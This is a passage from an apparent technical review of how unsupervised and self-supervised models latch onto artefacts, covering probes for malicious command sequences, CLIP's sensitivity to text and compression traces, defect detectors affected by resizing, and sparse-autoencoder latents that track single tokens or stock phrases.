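The commands came from an earlier experiment and formed sequences of ten, some safe and some malicious. The two kinds had similar lengths, so a probe could not separate them by length. But another artefact could have raised the scores, because a weaker language model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A feature that detected only this trace would rank a safe sequence above a malicious one in 58% of comparisons and tie in the other 42%, scoring 0.58 + 0.42/2 = 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, only easy-to-hard training on the larger Llama 3.1 70B scored above 0.75, reaching 0.87. There is no evidence that it used the trace, but its high score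 does not rule this out. Cues planted at random avoid this ambiguity, because following them cannot improve accuracy.

Unsupervised methods can also learn to detect which source a text came from. Canavan and colleagues mixed arithmetic solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would have been confident about the arithmetic and undecided about the opinions. Instead, CCS mostly learned to tell the two collections apart, and the repeated-prompting method labelled all politically liberal answers as correct.

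### Two attempts at a remedy

Canavan and colleagues tested whether labels from an easy task could steer an unsupervised search away from the wrong feature. They trained probes on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard task and a supervised loss on the easy number comparisons.

The researchers also hoped that truth would be among the salient features even when it was not the most salient, so they combined 128 or 256 random probes, or as many principal components, into an ensemble. In one version, they took a vote among the members, reversing the sign of each new probe that disagreed with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples. A second version drew on both hopes by giving more weight to members that did well on the easy task. A probe that scored 0.9 there received e⁴, or about 55, times the weight of one that scored 0.5.

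Both remedies helped in some tests, but neither was reliable. On LIAR, only ensembles of principal components produced labels that agreed better with factual accuracy than with political leaning, but on the online comments they failed to avoid the unwanted feature. Voting does not help if most ensemble members follow the same cue, and the weighted version depends on whether a probe that can compare numbers also separates truth from the cue in the harder task. On the mixture of arithmetic and politics, no unsupervised or easy-to-hard method, with or without these remedies, gave much more confident predictions for the arithmetic than for the opinions.

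## Image encoders that respond to text labels, compression and resizing

An experimenter can recompress a photograph or paste a logo into its corner without changing the subject. Few edits to a text leave its content this intact, so some of the best-controlled experiments on artefacts use images. They test encoders, the networks that turn a picture into an embedding. SimCLR and a similar model, Barlow Twins, learn only from altered copies of pictures. CLIP learns from captions and some of the other encoders learn from class labels, so those models are not purely unsupervised.

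### Lens fringes and colour histograms

Early self-supervised methods trained networks on puzzles whose answers came from the images themselves. Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, cut two patches from a photograph and trained a network to predict which of the eight positions around the first patch the second came from. They hoped that this would require recognising objects and their parts. The network could also find the answer from lines that ran through both patches, so they left a gap of half a patch between them and shifted each patch at random by up to seven pixels.

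The network could still solve some puzzles without recognising anything. A lens focuses each colour slightly differently, which in some cameras makes the green part of the picture a little smaller than the red and blue parts. From the resulting green and magenta fringes, the network could work out where in the frame each patch came from, and therefore the relative position of two patches. Doersch and colleagues noticed the problem when a search for similar patches returned some from the same part of the frame, regardless of their content.

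To test this, they trained a network to predict a patch's coordinates. On the tenth of images where it did best, its error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Removing the green-magenta contrast from every pixel raised the error to 0.321, so more than half of the network's advantage over guessing depended on that contrast. *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2020) supports this account using a network that learns to edit shortcuts out of pictures. For the patch-position task, that network mainly altered colour fringes at high-contrast edges. *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles* (2016) lists the same cue for a related task, along with similar brightness and contrast in adjacent tiles.

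Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) suspected that contrastively trained networks would match crops of the same photograph by colour, because such crops usually have similar colours and a colour histogram is enough to tell photographs apart. In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, the paper that introduced SimCLR, they therefore distorted the colours of the crops. When they increased the distortion from an eighth of full strength to full strength and added blur, a linear classifier's accuracy on the embeddings rose from 59.6% to 64.5%. The same changes lowered the accuracy of a network trained with labels from 77.0% to 75.4%.

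This difference fits their suspicion, because training with labels already penalises a network for relying on colour where colour is misleading. However, it is only indirect evidence of what the network had used before. Von Kügelgen and colleagues provide stronger evidence with rendered images, where training on small crops alone kept the background colour and lost the object.

SimCLR's developers also removed a shortcut that came from the training setup rather than the photographs. They trained on many processors, with both views of a picture on the same processor. If each processor rescaled the network's activations using only its own averages, those averages could help the network match the two views. They therefore computed the averages over all processors.

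### How BiLRP splits a similarity score

Doersch and colleagues found the lens fringes by chance. Kauffmann and colleagues searched for artefacts more systematically with BiLRP, which Eberle, Büttner and colleagues introduced in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020). BiLRP divides the similarity of two images among pairs of regions, one from each image, so an analyst does not have to guess the artefact in advance.

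The similarity is the dot product of the two embeddings. For a linear encoder with weights W, multiplying out the product gives one term for every pair of pixels:

y(x, x′) = Σ ⟨Wᵢ, Wⱼ⟩ · xᵢ · x′ⱼ,

where the sum runs over pixels i of the first image and j of the second, and Wᵢ holds the weights of pixel i. A deep network does not multiply out so neatly. BiLRP therefore builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from one output of a network and works backwards. At each layer, it divides a unit's score among the units that fed it, roughly in proportion to their contributions. BiLRP does this for every number in both embeddings and combines the results:

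R(i, j) = Σₘ rₘ(i) · r′ₘ(j),

where rₘ(i) is the part of the embedding's m-th number that LRP credits to region i of the first image, and r′ₘ(j) is the same for region j of the second.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two photographs of trucks have the embeddings (3, 1) and (2, 1), so their similarity is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. In the first photograph, LRP attributes the 3 to a logo and the 1 to the truck. In the second, it attributes 1.5 of the 2 to a logo, and the remaining 0.5 and all of the 1 to the truck. The pair of logos then contributes 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 to the similarity, the first logo and the second truck contribute 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, and the pair of trucks contributes 1 × 1 = 1. These contributions add up to 7, and most of the similarity comes from the logos.

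Eberle and colleagues prove that BiLRP's scores add up to the similarity in networks that have no constant terms and whose units set negative values to zero. Many other ways of dividing the similarity would give the same total, so the proof does not establish that BiLRP's division is right. For this reason, they also tested BiLRP on networks trained to copy a hand-written similarity function whose correct explanation they knew. Analysts see explanations only for the pairs of images they choose, so they need other tests to learn how much an artefact matters overall.

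### Written marks on X-rays

PubMedCLIP is a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images and their captions. Kauffmann and colleagues used it on X-rays from two sources. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) supplied 2,597 images, all from before the pandemic. A GitHub collection assembled from many places supplied 342 images of COVID-19 patients and 193 of other people. BiLRP traced the similarity between pairs of COVID-19 images to the text-like markings mentioned earlier.

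A linear classifier trained on the embeddings had a balanced accuracy of 88.6% (the average of its accuracies on people with and without COVID-19). It made no errors on the NIH test images, but on the GitHub images its balanced accuracy was 75.2%, and it diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the people who did not have it. That rate comes from 10 errors on 25 images, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 21% to 61%.

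The false positives do not by themselves show a fault in PubMedCLIP. All the COVID-19 images came from GitHub and most of the others from the NIH, so telling the sources apart helped the classifier fit the labels. Kauffmann and colleagues applied LRP to the classifier and found that its negative diagnoses relied on markings in the upper right corner. GitHub's negative images have different markings from the NIH images, which probably explains why the classifier often labelled them positive. The study did not compare PubMedCLIP with an encoder trained on class labels, so the error rate does not show how much the encoder contributed and how much the classifier's training data did. The evidence about the encoder comes from BiLRP.

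### A logo on every truck

BiLRP showed that CLIP matched two photographs of garbage trucks partly by a written logo in the lower left corner. Kauffmann and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the embeddings of several encoders to distinguish eight kinds of truck. They then inserted a similar logo into all 400 test images, so that it no longer indicated the kind of truck.

With CLIP, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Errors rose from 60 to 78, and in 43 of those 78 the classifier chose "garbage truck". Accuracy hardly changed with the other encoders. It went from 74.8% to 74.5% with SimCLR, stayed at 80.2% with Barlow Twins, and went from 83.8% to 83.2% with an encoder trained on class labels. CLIP's embedding therefore encodes the logo in a way that affected the classifier, but the classifier was still right on four images out of five, so it must have relied mainly on other information.

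CLIP's training data help explain why it responds to writing. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) examined almost two billion images from LAION-2B, a collection of captioned web images used to train models of this type. Text appears in 54.6% of the images, and about a third of all the images contain at least one word that also appears in the caption. A model can match such an image to its caption by reading the word.

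Lin and colleagues painted over the text in images and measured CLIP's similarity score for each image and its caption. The average score fell from 0.336 to 0.297. When they instead painted over areas matching where text appeared in other images, it fell only to 0.326, so most of the drop came from losing the text.

LAION's developers used CLIP to select the data and dropped pairs that scored below 0.28, which favoured images containing text that matched the caption. OpenCLIP, a later model trained on the collection, responds to text even more strongly than the original CLIP. Lin and colleagues also trained new models on pairs with repeated words. These models learned to spot text but lost most of their ability to handle other image-text tasks without further training.

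Kauffmann and colleagues suspected a similar problem in photographs of fish, where BiLRP showed that CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins responded to the people holding the fish. They tested classifiers on photographs that included people, weighted so that no kind of fish dominated. Accuracy with Barlow Twins was 75.6%, compared with 83.1% on the original test set and 81.1% on photographs without people. Accuracy with SimCLR fell from 82.2% on the original test set to 78.6% on photographs with people, but it was also 78.4% on photographs without people. The presence of people therefore cannot explain SimCLR's lower score, although its errors suggest that it relied on people to some extent. In more than 70% of those errors, the classifier wrongly chose one of the six kinds of fish most often photographed with people, compared with 55.4% for the encoder trained on class labels.

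### A defect detector that relied on crude resizing

Factories have many photographs of good products and few of defective ones. An anomaly detector therefore learns from the good ones and flags anything too different from them. Kauffmann and colleagues built a simple detector of this kind, D2Neighbors, which scores an image x by

score(x) = softminⱼ ‖x − uⱼ‖²,

where the uⱼ are the training images and softmin is a smooth version of the minimum. They tested it on bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood, five product categories in which it did well.

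To see which details contributed to the score, they divided each image into patterns of different frequency. Low frequencies describe gradual changes across the image and high frequencies describe changes from one pixel to the next. If the patterns vₖ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the squared distance splits exactly:

‖x − u‖² = Σₖ (vₖ · (x − u))².

Much of the score came from the defects, but part came from high frequencies in irrelevant places, such as wood grain or the individual bristles of a toothbrush.

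These high frequencies were stronger because the researchers had shrunk the photographs by nearest-neighbour interpolation, which keeps one original pixel for each new one and discards the rest. This leaves jagged noise. When they resized the test images with a method that blends neighbouring pixels, image quality improved, but the F-score fell from 0.92 to 0.80 and the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%.

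Better images can make a detector miss defects. Suppose that noise adds 6 to every score, a defect adds 3, and the detector flags anything above 8. A good product scores 6 and a defective one scores 9. If the test images become smoother while the training images stay noisy, noise adds only 3, so the defective product scores 6 and passes inspection. Resetting the threshold might catch some of these defects, but only if somebody noticed the change.

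The distance formula also affects how much the noise matters. Suppose noise changes 10,000 pixels by 0.1 each and a defect changes 100 pixels by 1 each. Adding up the absolute differences gives 1,000 for the noise and 100 for the defect. Squared differences give 100 for each, and fourth powers give 1 for the noise and 100 for the defect. In the experiments, the change in resizing likewise lowered the F-score by 0.19 with absolute differences, 0.12 with squares and 0.08 with fourth powers.

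The score of PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector that compares features from a pretrained network, also fell, from 0.92 to 0.85. Its largest drop was on toothbrushes, from 0.89 to 0.64.

### Repairing the model itself

Kauffmann and colleagues repaired the models instead of the classifiers built on them, so that every later use would benefit. For the detectors, they blurred all images before training and testing. D2Neighbors then scored 0.93 on the images with better resizing, and PatchCore scored 0.96. The defects in these products mostly appear at middle frequencies, which the blur preserves, but blurring would work poorly for defects as fine as the noise.

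Each feature map in an early layer of CLIP records where in the image a particular pattern occurs. The researchers removed the maps that responded most strongly to text and retrained the truck classifier.

| Feature maps removed | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, logo on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| 1 | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 84.0% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
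| 20 | 81.2% | 81.2% |

Removing five or ten maps eliminated almost all of the logo's effect without reducing accuracy, but removing twenty also made the model worse at recognising trucks. To use the method, one has to know what the artefact is and choose a suitable number of maps to remove. Kauffmann and colleagues did not report a similar repair for the X-rays or the fish. The repair could also make the encoder worse for users who care about the text in images, such as someone searching for photographs of shop signs.

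### Compression and camera traces

Many processing traces, unlike logos, are invisible to people. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested whether 47 encoders pick up traces of how photographs were taken and processed. Of these encoders, 24 had learned from captions, 11 from class labels and 12 from images alone.

For the first measure, metadata prediction, the researchers gave each image one of six JPEG compression settings at random and trained a linear classifier, or probe, to identify the setting from the image's embedding. Because the settings were assigned at random, the subject of the photograph gave no clue to them. Guessing would be right 16.7% of the time, but the classifier was more than 80% accurate with some caption-trained encoders.

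Camera metadata need a different test because the choice of camera correlates with the choice of subject. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with records of the camera and its settings. They covered the central 95% of each image to hide most of the subject, and put different photographers in the training and test sets. With every caption-trained encoder, a probe was more than 20% accurate at identifying the camera's manufacturer from nine options, compared with 11% for guessing. With some encoders, its accuracy exceeded 30%. Accuracy was higher on uncovered images, which suggests that the subject also gives clues to the camera.

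The other measure, distraction, tests whether a trace interferes with recognising the subject. A nearest-neighbour classifier assigns a test image the class of the images closest to it. In one condition, images of the correct class have the same compression as the test image and all others have a different one. In the other condition, only images of the wrong classes share its compression. The distraction score is the difference in accuracy between the two conditions.

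Suppose that a test image has a similarity of 0.70 to an image of the correct class and 0.65 to one of a wrong class, and that sharing a compression setting adds 0.10. If only the correct image shares the test image's setting, it is the closer match by 0.80 to 0.65. If only the wrong image shares it, the wrong image is the closer match by 0.75 to 0.70. If neither shares it, the correct image is still the closer match, so an ordinary robustness test that compresses all the test images differently from the training images would not reveal the problem. In practice, Ramos and colleagues found that accuracy stayed close to normal when the setting had no connection with the class, but changed substantially for some encoders when it did. Compression had the largest effect and the type of interpolation had almost none.

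They also photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder should rank the other photograph of the same scene first. All the encoders did worse when the wrong answers came from the same type of camera as the query, and one fell from almost perfect to below 85%. The caption-trained encoders were the most affected in these tests, while those trained on images alone were the least affected by processing traces.

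### Tying compression to classes

In *Invisible Shortcuts* (August 2026), Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues tested whether encoders learn these traces because the traces correlate with an image's subject. They defined 22 JPEG settings by combining 11 quality levels with two ways of storing colour, and randomly assigned one to each of the 1,000 classes in the ImageNet image collection. Each training image received its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. At p = 1, the setting narrows the choice from 1,000 classes to about 45, giving 4.5 of the 10 bits needed to identify the class.

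The researchers trained the same network, with class labels, at several values of p. At p = 0, a probe could hardly identify the compression. As p rose, metadata prediction and distraction increased. At high values of p, the network became worse at recognising ordinary test images but better at recognising those compressed with the same settings as the training classes. A developer who tested only on data from the same source would therefore have mistaken the shortcut for an improvement.

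Networks trained with stronger links between compression and class also became better at encoding resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture, although the researchers had not manipulated these. The networks seem to have learned to use fine pixel detail in general. A comparison of layers also suggests this. Both a network trained on the original images and one trained with strong links encoded compression in their early layers. In deeper layers, the information faded in the first network but kept growing in the second.

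In a second experiment, Stojnić and colleagues used about 40 million images with camera data from a newer release of LAION-2B. They sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and found, for example, that photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of building plots. They then made three subsets of 6.4 million images and measured the association between topic and camera data with Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association). It was 0.166 in the weakest subset, 0.255 in a random one and 0.396 in the strongest.

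Encoders trained on the strongest subset with CLIP's objective had the highest distraction scores and were the worst at recognising subjects, while those trained on the weakest subset tended to have the lowest distraction scores and were the best at recognition. Metadata prediction followed this pattern less clearly. The comparison is also less controlled than the compression experiment, because the researchers selected different photographs for each subset instead of editing the same ones.

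### Augmentation and adversarial correction

Augmentation can make a trace useless during training. Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP-style model on 15 million captioned images, with and without random colour changes, greyscale conversion and blur. The augmentations made processing settings much harder to predict and much less distracting. Camera data also became harder to predict, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

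Stojnić and colleagues compared the same augmentations with a correction applied after training. The correction adds one linear layer to a finished encoder. A classifier first learns to predict the compression setting from the layer's output. The layer then learns to make the classifier's predictions uninformative and to push apart the embeddings of images that share a setting, while keeping each embedding close to its original. These two steps alternate ten times. The table gives the results for a network trained on ImageNet's class labels, with distraction scores in percentage points.

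| Treatment | Compression predicted | Manufacturer predicted | Classes recognised | Distraction by compression | Distraction by camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 37.3% | 23.8% | 78.2% | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Augmentation | 30.7% | 21.4% | 77.3% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Adversarial correction | 31.2% | 19.4% | 77.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Both | 24.7% | 18.9% | 76.5% | 0.3 | 1.6 |

The correction used only compression labels, yet it also reduced sensitivity to the camera. With both treatments, compression could still be identified above the chance level of 16.7%, but it hardly affected recognition any more. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.7 percentage points. Augmentation also raised accuracy on unusual images, from 26.4% to 30.0% on a set of sketches. When applied to released encoders, the correction maintained or slightly improved recognition on ordinary images. On unusual images, it sometimes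 worsened recognition for encoders that were not very sensitive to begin with, such as DINOv2.

Augmentation is less suitable when the content is fine detail. In *CytoNet*, Schiffer, Boztoprak and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder on microscope images of brain tissue, where the arrangement of cells is the content. They avoided the usual augmentations because these can alter that arrangement while leaving blood vessels and the folding of the cortex intact. As in the augmentation theorem, an encoder would then treat the vessels and folding as content. Instead, they trained the encoder to give similar embeddings to patches that are close together in the cortex.

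The embeddings still formed a separate group for each brain, which may reflect real anatomical differences as well as traces of preparation. Tests on one brain gave a more specific sign of a shortcut. The R² for predicting a patch's left-right position was 0.71 when training had included that brain and 0.02 when it had not, although the prediction of most structural properties hardly changed. The encoder had probably learned details peculiar to that brain that reveal a patch's position, as lens fringes did for Doersch and colleagues.

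### The learning method or the data?

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the shortcuts they found more to the learning method than to the data. Stojnić and colleagues say that correlations in the training data make encoders sensitive to metadata. Both could be right, since the two groups mostly studied different artefacts, but some of their results are relevant to both explanations.

The defect detector is the clearest evidence that the learning method plays a role. It learned only from good products, so there were no labels or captions for the noise to correlate with, and changing the distance formula changed the damage. The truck experiment is weaker evidence. CLIP responded to the logo and SimCLR did not, but CLIP had also learned from different images, with captions that often repeat the text. Kauffmann and colleagues say CLIP responded to the logo because text helps match images to captions.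 How much it helps depends on what the captions contain. Ramos and colleagues' experiment also supports a role for the method, since changing only the augmentations changed the sensitivity.

The compression experiment is the clearest evidence that training data can cause the shortcut, because Stojnić and colleagues changed only the link between compression settings and classes. It does not show that this link is the main cause in released encoders. Sensitivity at p = 0 could be low because random compression removes the natural correlation, or because it acts as an augmentation that teaches the network to ignore compression.

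Neither explanation fully accounts for two results. SigLIP learns from captions without heavy augmentation, yet it encodes less information about compression than other models of its type. Stojnić and colleagues also trained a network on artificially generated images that all had the same compression setting, and it was about as sensitive to compression as a network trained on photographs. They suggest that image generators reproduce traces from their own training photographs. Alternatively, networks may become sensitive to pixel detail because fine texture helps to distinguish classes, even when metadata and class are uncorrelated.

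Models that learn from images alone do not need such a correlation either. Two crops of one photograph share a camera and a compression history, so the traces these leave can help the model match the crops whatever the photograph shows. An author's identity can help match two passages of a post in the same way. Heavy augmentation makes these traces less reliable, which may be why these models were the least sensitive to processing in the tests by Ramos and colleagues.

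## Sparse autoencoder features that follow tokens and formatting

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for features in a language model's internal activity. The largest autoencoders have millions of latents, too many to study by hand, so analysts usually have another language model describe each latent from a few examples. The description may name a concept when the latent depends on a phrase, a punctuation mark or a trace left by data preparation.

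### How a latent gets its name

Analysts run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages on which a latent is most active. They highlight the tokens where it is active and ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common. To check the description, they have a language model use it to predict where the latent is active in new passages.

One way to score the predictions is fuzzing, in which the scoring model sees passages with some tokens highlighted and decides whether those tokens activate the latent. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) instead had a model sort 50 texts by how strongly they should activate the latent. Their score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual levels, so 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation.

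A description can get a perfect score and still be inaccurate. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a latent that is active on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the collection, the description will probably mention only "Tom", but it will still score perfectly because the test passages come from the same collection. In an informal check, Dugan and colleagues had language models turn some descriptions into search patterns and compared the matches with the latents' activity. About half of the descriptions were almost exactly right, and the others were too broad to varying degrees.

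An analyst can mistake a latent that detects a stock phrase for one that detects a concept. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a recipe, a laptop review and two pieces of mathematical reasoning that begin with "Wait". A latent that detects only the word "wait" would activate on both pieces of reasoning but not on the recipe or the review. An analyst who saw its top passages might label it "checking one's own argument", and that label would predict its activations well on new texts of the same kinds. Editing the texts would expose the mistake, because adding "Wait" to the recipe would activate the latent and deleting the word from the reasoning would stop it from activating.

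Some latents also miss texts that fit their description. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) showed 15 passages that activated a latent to GPT-4.1-mini, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of these also activated the latent. Of 1,347 latents with a description score of at least 0.9 in a large SAE, 82 responded to at most half of the new passages, and 23 to at most a fifth. Poor imitations were not the main reason, since human judges called 79% of the passages that failed to activate a latent indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for real activating passages. Most well-described latents responded reliably, although the study left out rare latents and those that needed a long context.

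### Latents tied to single tokens

Many latents respond to little more than the current token or the few before it. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) estimate that 35 to 45% of the latents in a public set of SAEs trained on GPT-2 small mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. At layer 8, 76% of latents were active on at least one token when it was fed to the model by itself.

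They also labelled the first 21 latents of that layer by hand. Nine responded to a single token, such as "told", "example" or "With". Four responded to a small set of tokens, such as "weeks", "months" and "years", and three to sets of pairs, such as a number followed by the "s" in "20s". The other five used more of the context or had no clear meaning.

Dooms and Wilhelm give two reasons for this pattern. Some short sequences are more than a million times as common as others, so reconstructing them well greatly reduces the average error. The model's activations at a token also stay similar to those it produces for that token alone, even in late layers. A frequent token is therefore both a common and a strong cue, so giving it a latent reduces the error more than giving one to a rarer or weaker cue.

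Their remedy adds a table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The SAE adds the current token's vector to its reconstruction, so the latents only have to supply the rest. Fewer than 5% of latents in these SAEs were active on any single token. In a blind comparison, the researchers rated 20 latents per SAE for complexity, from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep meaning. The average for TopK SAEs rose from 1.7 to 3.0, though the sample was small.

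A latent tied to a token is a shortcut only if someone interprets it as something broader. If an analyst labels a latent "the word *told*", the word is the intended content and the label is accurate. The same latent would be a poor measure of reported speech, because it would miss "she said that" and "according to the minister".

### Trying to falsify "reasoning" latents

Ma and colleagues tested whether latents that seem to represent reasoning depend on particular words. They used two collections of worked reasoning, one of difficult mathematics problems and one of general questions, and compared each with ordinary web text. For every latent, they took its highest activity in each 64-token passage and calculated Cohen's d, the difference between the average for reasoning text and the average for web text, divided by the typical spread within a group. The 100 latents with the highest d became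 candidates, as in earlier studies that had reported reasoning features.

This selection cannot separate reasoning from its usual wording, because the collections differ in both. The researchers therefore found the tokens on which each candidate was most active and inserted three of them into passages of web text. They put the tokens at the start, scattered them through the passage or replaced other words with them. They also tried pairs and triples of tokens, with and without the words that usually come before them. They scored each candidate by its largest response to any of these insertions. They counted a rise as large if d was at least 0.8, and as some effect if d was at least 0.2 and the rise was statistically significant.

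Candidates that did not respond went on to a second test, with at most 20 per combination of model, layer and collection. Gemini 3 Pro read a latent's top passages and proposed a pattern that might explain them. It then wrote text that followed the pattern but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased the original reasoning to avoid the pattern. Text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it produced more than half of the latent's highest activity on the original samples. A paraphrase counted if it produced less than 5% of that highest activity. The search ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early once it had three counterexamples of each kind.

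The ranges in the table cover the layers and collections tested for each model.

| Model | Large effect of inserted tokens | Any effect | Latents in second test | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 23–54% | 45–83% | 117 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 39–66% | 72–90% | 91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25–46% | 59–77% | 40 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26–37% | 67–83% | 37 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6–8% | 43–46% | 40 | 0 |
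| Gemma 2 2B | 1–2% | 43–56% | 40 | 0 |

None of the 365 latents in the second test met the researchers' criteria for a reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out", and others to formal phrases such as "We are given". The result was the same when the researchers chose candidates by other measures of how well they separated the two kinds of text.

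The insertion test gives strong evidence that simple trigger words explain much of the activity of many latents in the Gemma 3 models. They explain much less in the Gemma 2 models, where few candidates showed a large effect. The second test is harder to interpret because Gemini searched specifically for failures and also made the final classification, and a few failures do not show how often a latent would be wrong on ordinary text. Since no latent passed, the results also cannot show that the test would recognise a reasoning feature. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single latents chosen in this way. A model could still represent reasoning through many latents together, or through latents that respond to both a phrase and the reasoning around it.

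### Why sparsity may favour a fixed phrase

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect such latents. They describe the model's activity during reasoning as

h = a·v₁ + b·g,

where v₁ is the direction of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait". The vector g is random, has an average squared length of 1 and spreads evenly over k − 1 other directions. It stands for the many ways to word and arrange the same reasoning. The SAE in this argument is ideal, with one latent for each direction. As in the earlier calculation for a single cue, the penalty lowers each latent's strength by λ/2, and any latent weaker than that drops to zero.

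With a = b = 1 and λ = 0.5, the cue's latent falls from 1 to 0.75 and keeps 56% of the cue's squared size. If the rest of the activity spreads over 4 directions, its typical size in each is 0.5, and the latents keep 42% of its squared size on average. With 100 directions, the typical size is 0.1, so most values fall below the cutoff of 0.25 and the latents keep about 0.24% of its squared size on average. A TopK SAE has a similar limit because a few active latents cannot cover many directions.

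The argument depends on the assumption that different wordings of a piece of reasoning share no direction apart from the cue. If the model represented reasoning along one stable direction, the SAE could keep that direction as easily as it keeps "wait". The calculation also starts from a finished set of latents and does not describe how training finds them. It explains how an SAE could keep a phrase instead of the reasoning, but only experiments can establish whether reasoning is as scattered across directions as the argument requires.

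### Latents from networks that have learned nothing

A good description score is evidence that a latent reflects something the model learned only if latents from an untrained model score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this on the Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They compared SAEs trained on the finished models with SAEs trained on several random versions. One version was the model before its first training step. In another, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread. They sampled 100 latents from each SAE and scored their descriptions by fuzzing.

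For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider for small models, and an earlier study of one-layer models had found that such scores separated trained from random networks. Heap and colleagues also ran a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred. Scores in this control were close to chance, so the scoring method did not give every description a high score.

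The control suggests that random networks preserve information about which word is in the input. A random network still gives each word in its vocabulary a fixed vector, and its layers pass on much of that information. An SAE can therefore find a latent for "told" even though the network has never learned what the word means. A latent for one word is easy to describe, so it scores well.

A second measure did distinguish the trained networks from the random ones. Heap and colleagues used entropy to calculate how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, as Thompson and Mimno had done for authors. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but generally stayed lower in the random ones, which is consistent with latents that respond to single tokens. High entropy alone does not indicate abstraction, however, because the control with inconsistent vectors also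 had high entropy.

These results mean that an average description score cannot establish that an SAE has found learned concepts. A researcher who reports such a score needs to compare it with the score for a random network. Heap and colleagues point out that the results do not imply that latents from trained models are meaningless.

### Latents that detect machine-written text

Some detectors of machine-written text use SAE latents. The SAE learns without labels, and a classifier then uses labelled examples to decide which latents indicate a human or a machine. Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) did this in *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, using the language model Gemma 2 2B and a large collection that combines several older data sets. Human texts in the collection often have a space before a comma, or a comma straight after a line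 break, and the researchers attribute both to earlier processing of the older data. GPT-4o's texts almost always contain double line breaks.

Kuznetsov and colleagues looked for latents that follow such quirks by comparing human texts of the same kind with and without each quirk. Only two of the latents they found at layer 16 were also among the best detectors of text from particular models. One detected text from GPT models and responded to rows of more than three dots. The other detected text from the Bloom models and responded to the same dots and to commas after line breaks. They therefore concluded that most quirks had little influence on the important latents.

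Dugan and colleagues trained detectors on the same collection and found more influential quirks. For one detector, they adapted existing SAEs to these texts and kept only latents with description scores above 0.85. Its strongest evidence for a human author was a latent for commas after a line break. The next strongest was a latent for the 0 in "URL_0", apparently a placeholder for a web address. Adapting the SAEs to the collection may have allowed them to learn latents that follow its quirks. Neither latent would help the detector recognise a student's writing as human if it contained only ordinary commas and real web addresses.

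Yet this kind of detector still performed well on new data. The table gives F-scores for detectors restricted to latents with description scores above 0.7, and for two detectors that use no latents. The first column covers held-out texts from the training sources, and the others cover different test collections.

| Detector | Training sources | New set 1 | New set 2 | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
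| Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuned to detect machine text | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Latents of the fine-tuned model | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Latents of the original model, adapted SAEs | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Latents of the original model, existing SAEs | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Hand-designed measures of style | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

Fine-tuning the language model improved detection on the training sources but made it less reliable on two of the new collections, and the fine-tuned model's latents had the same weakness. The original model's latents transferred better, perhaps because that model had already learned broad differences between human and machine text. Dugan and colleagues caution that the new collections are partly familiar, since training and testing both include material such as Wikipedia articles and scientific abstracts. The scores also measure whole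 detectors, so a few unreliable latents could go unnoticed.

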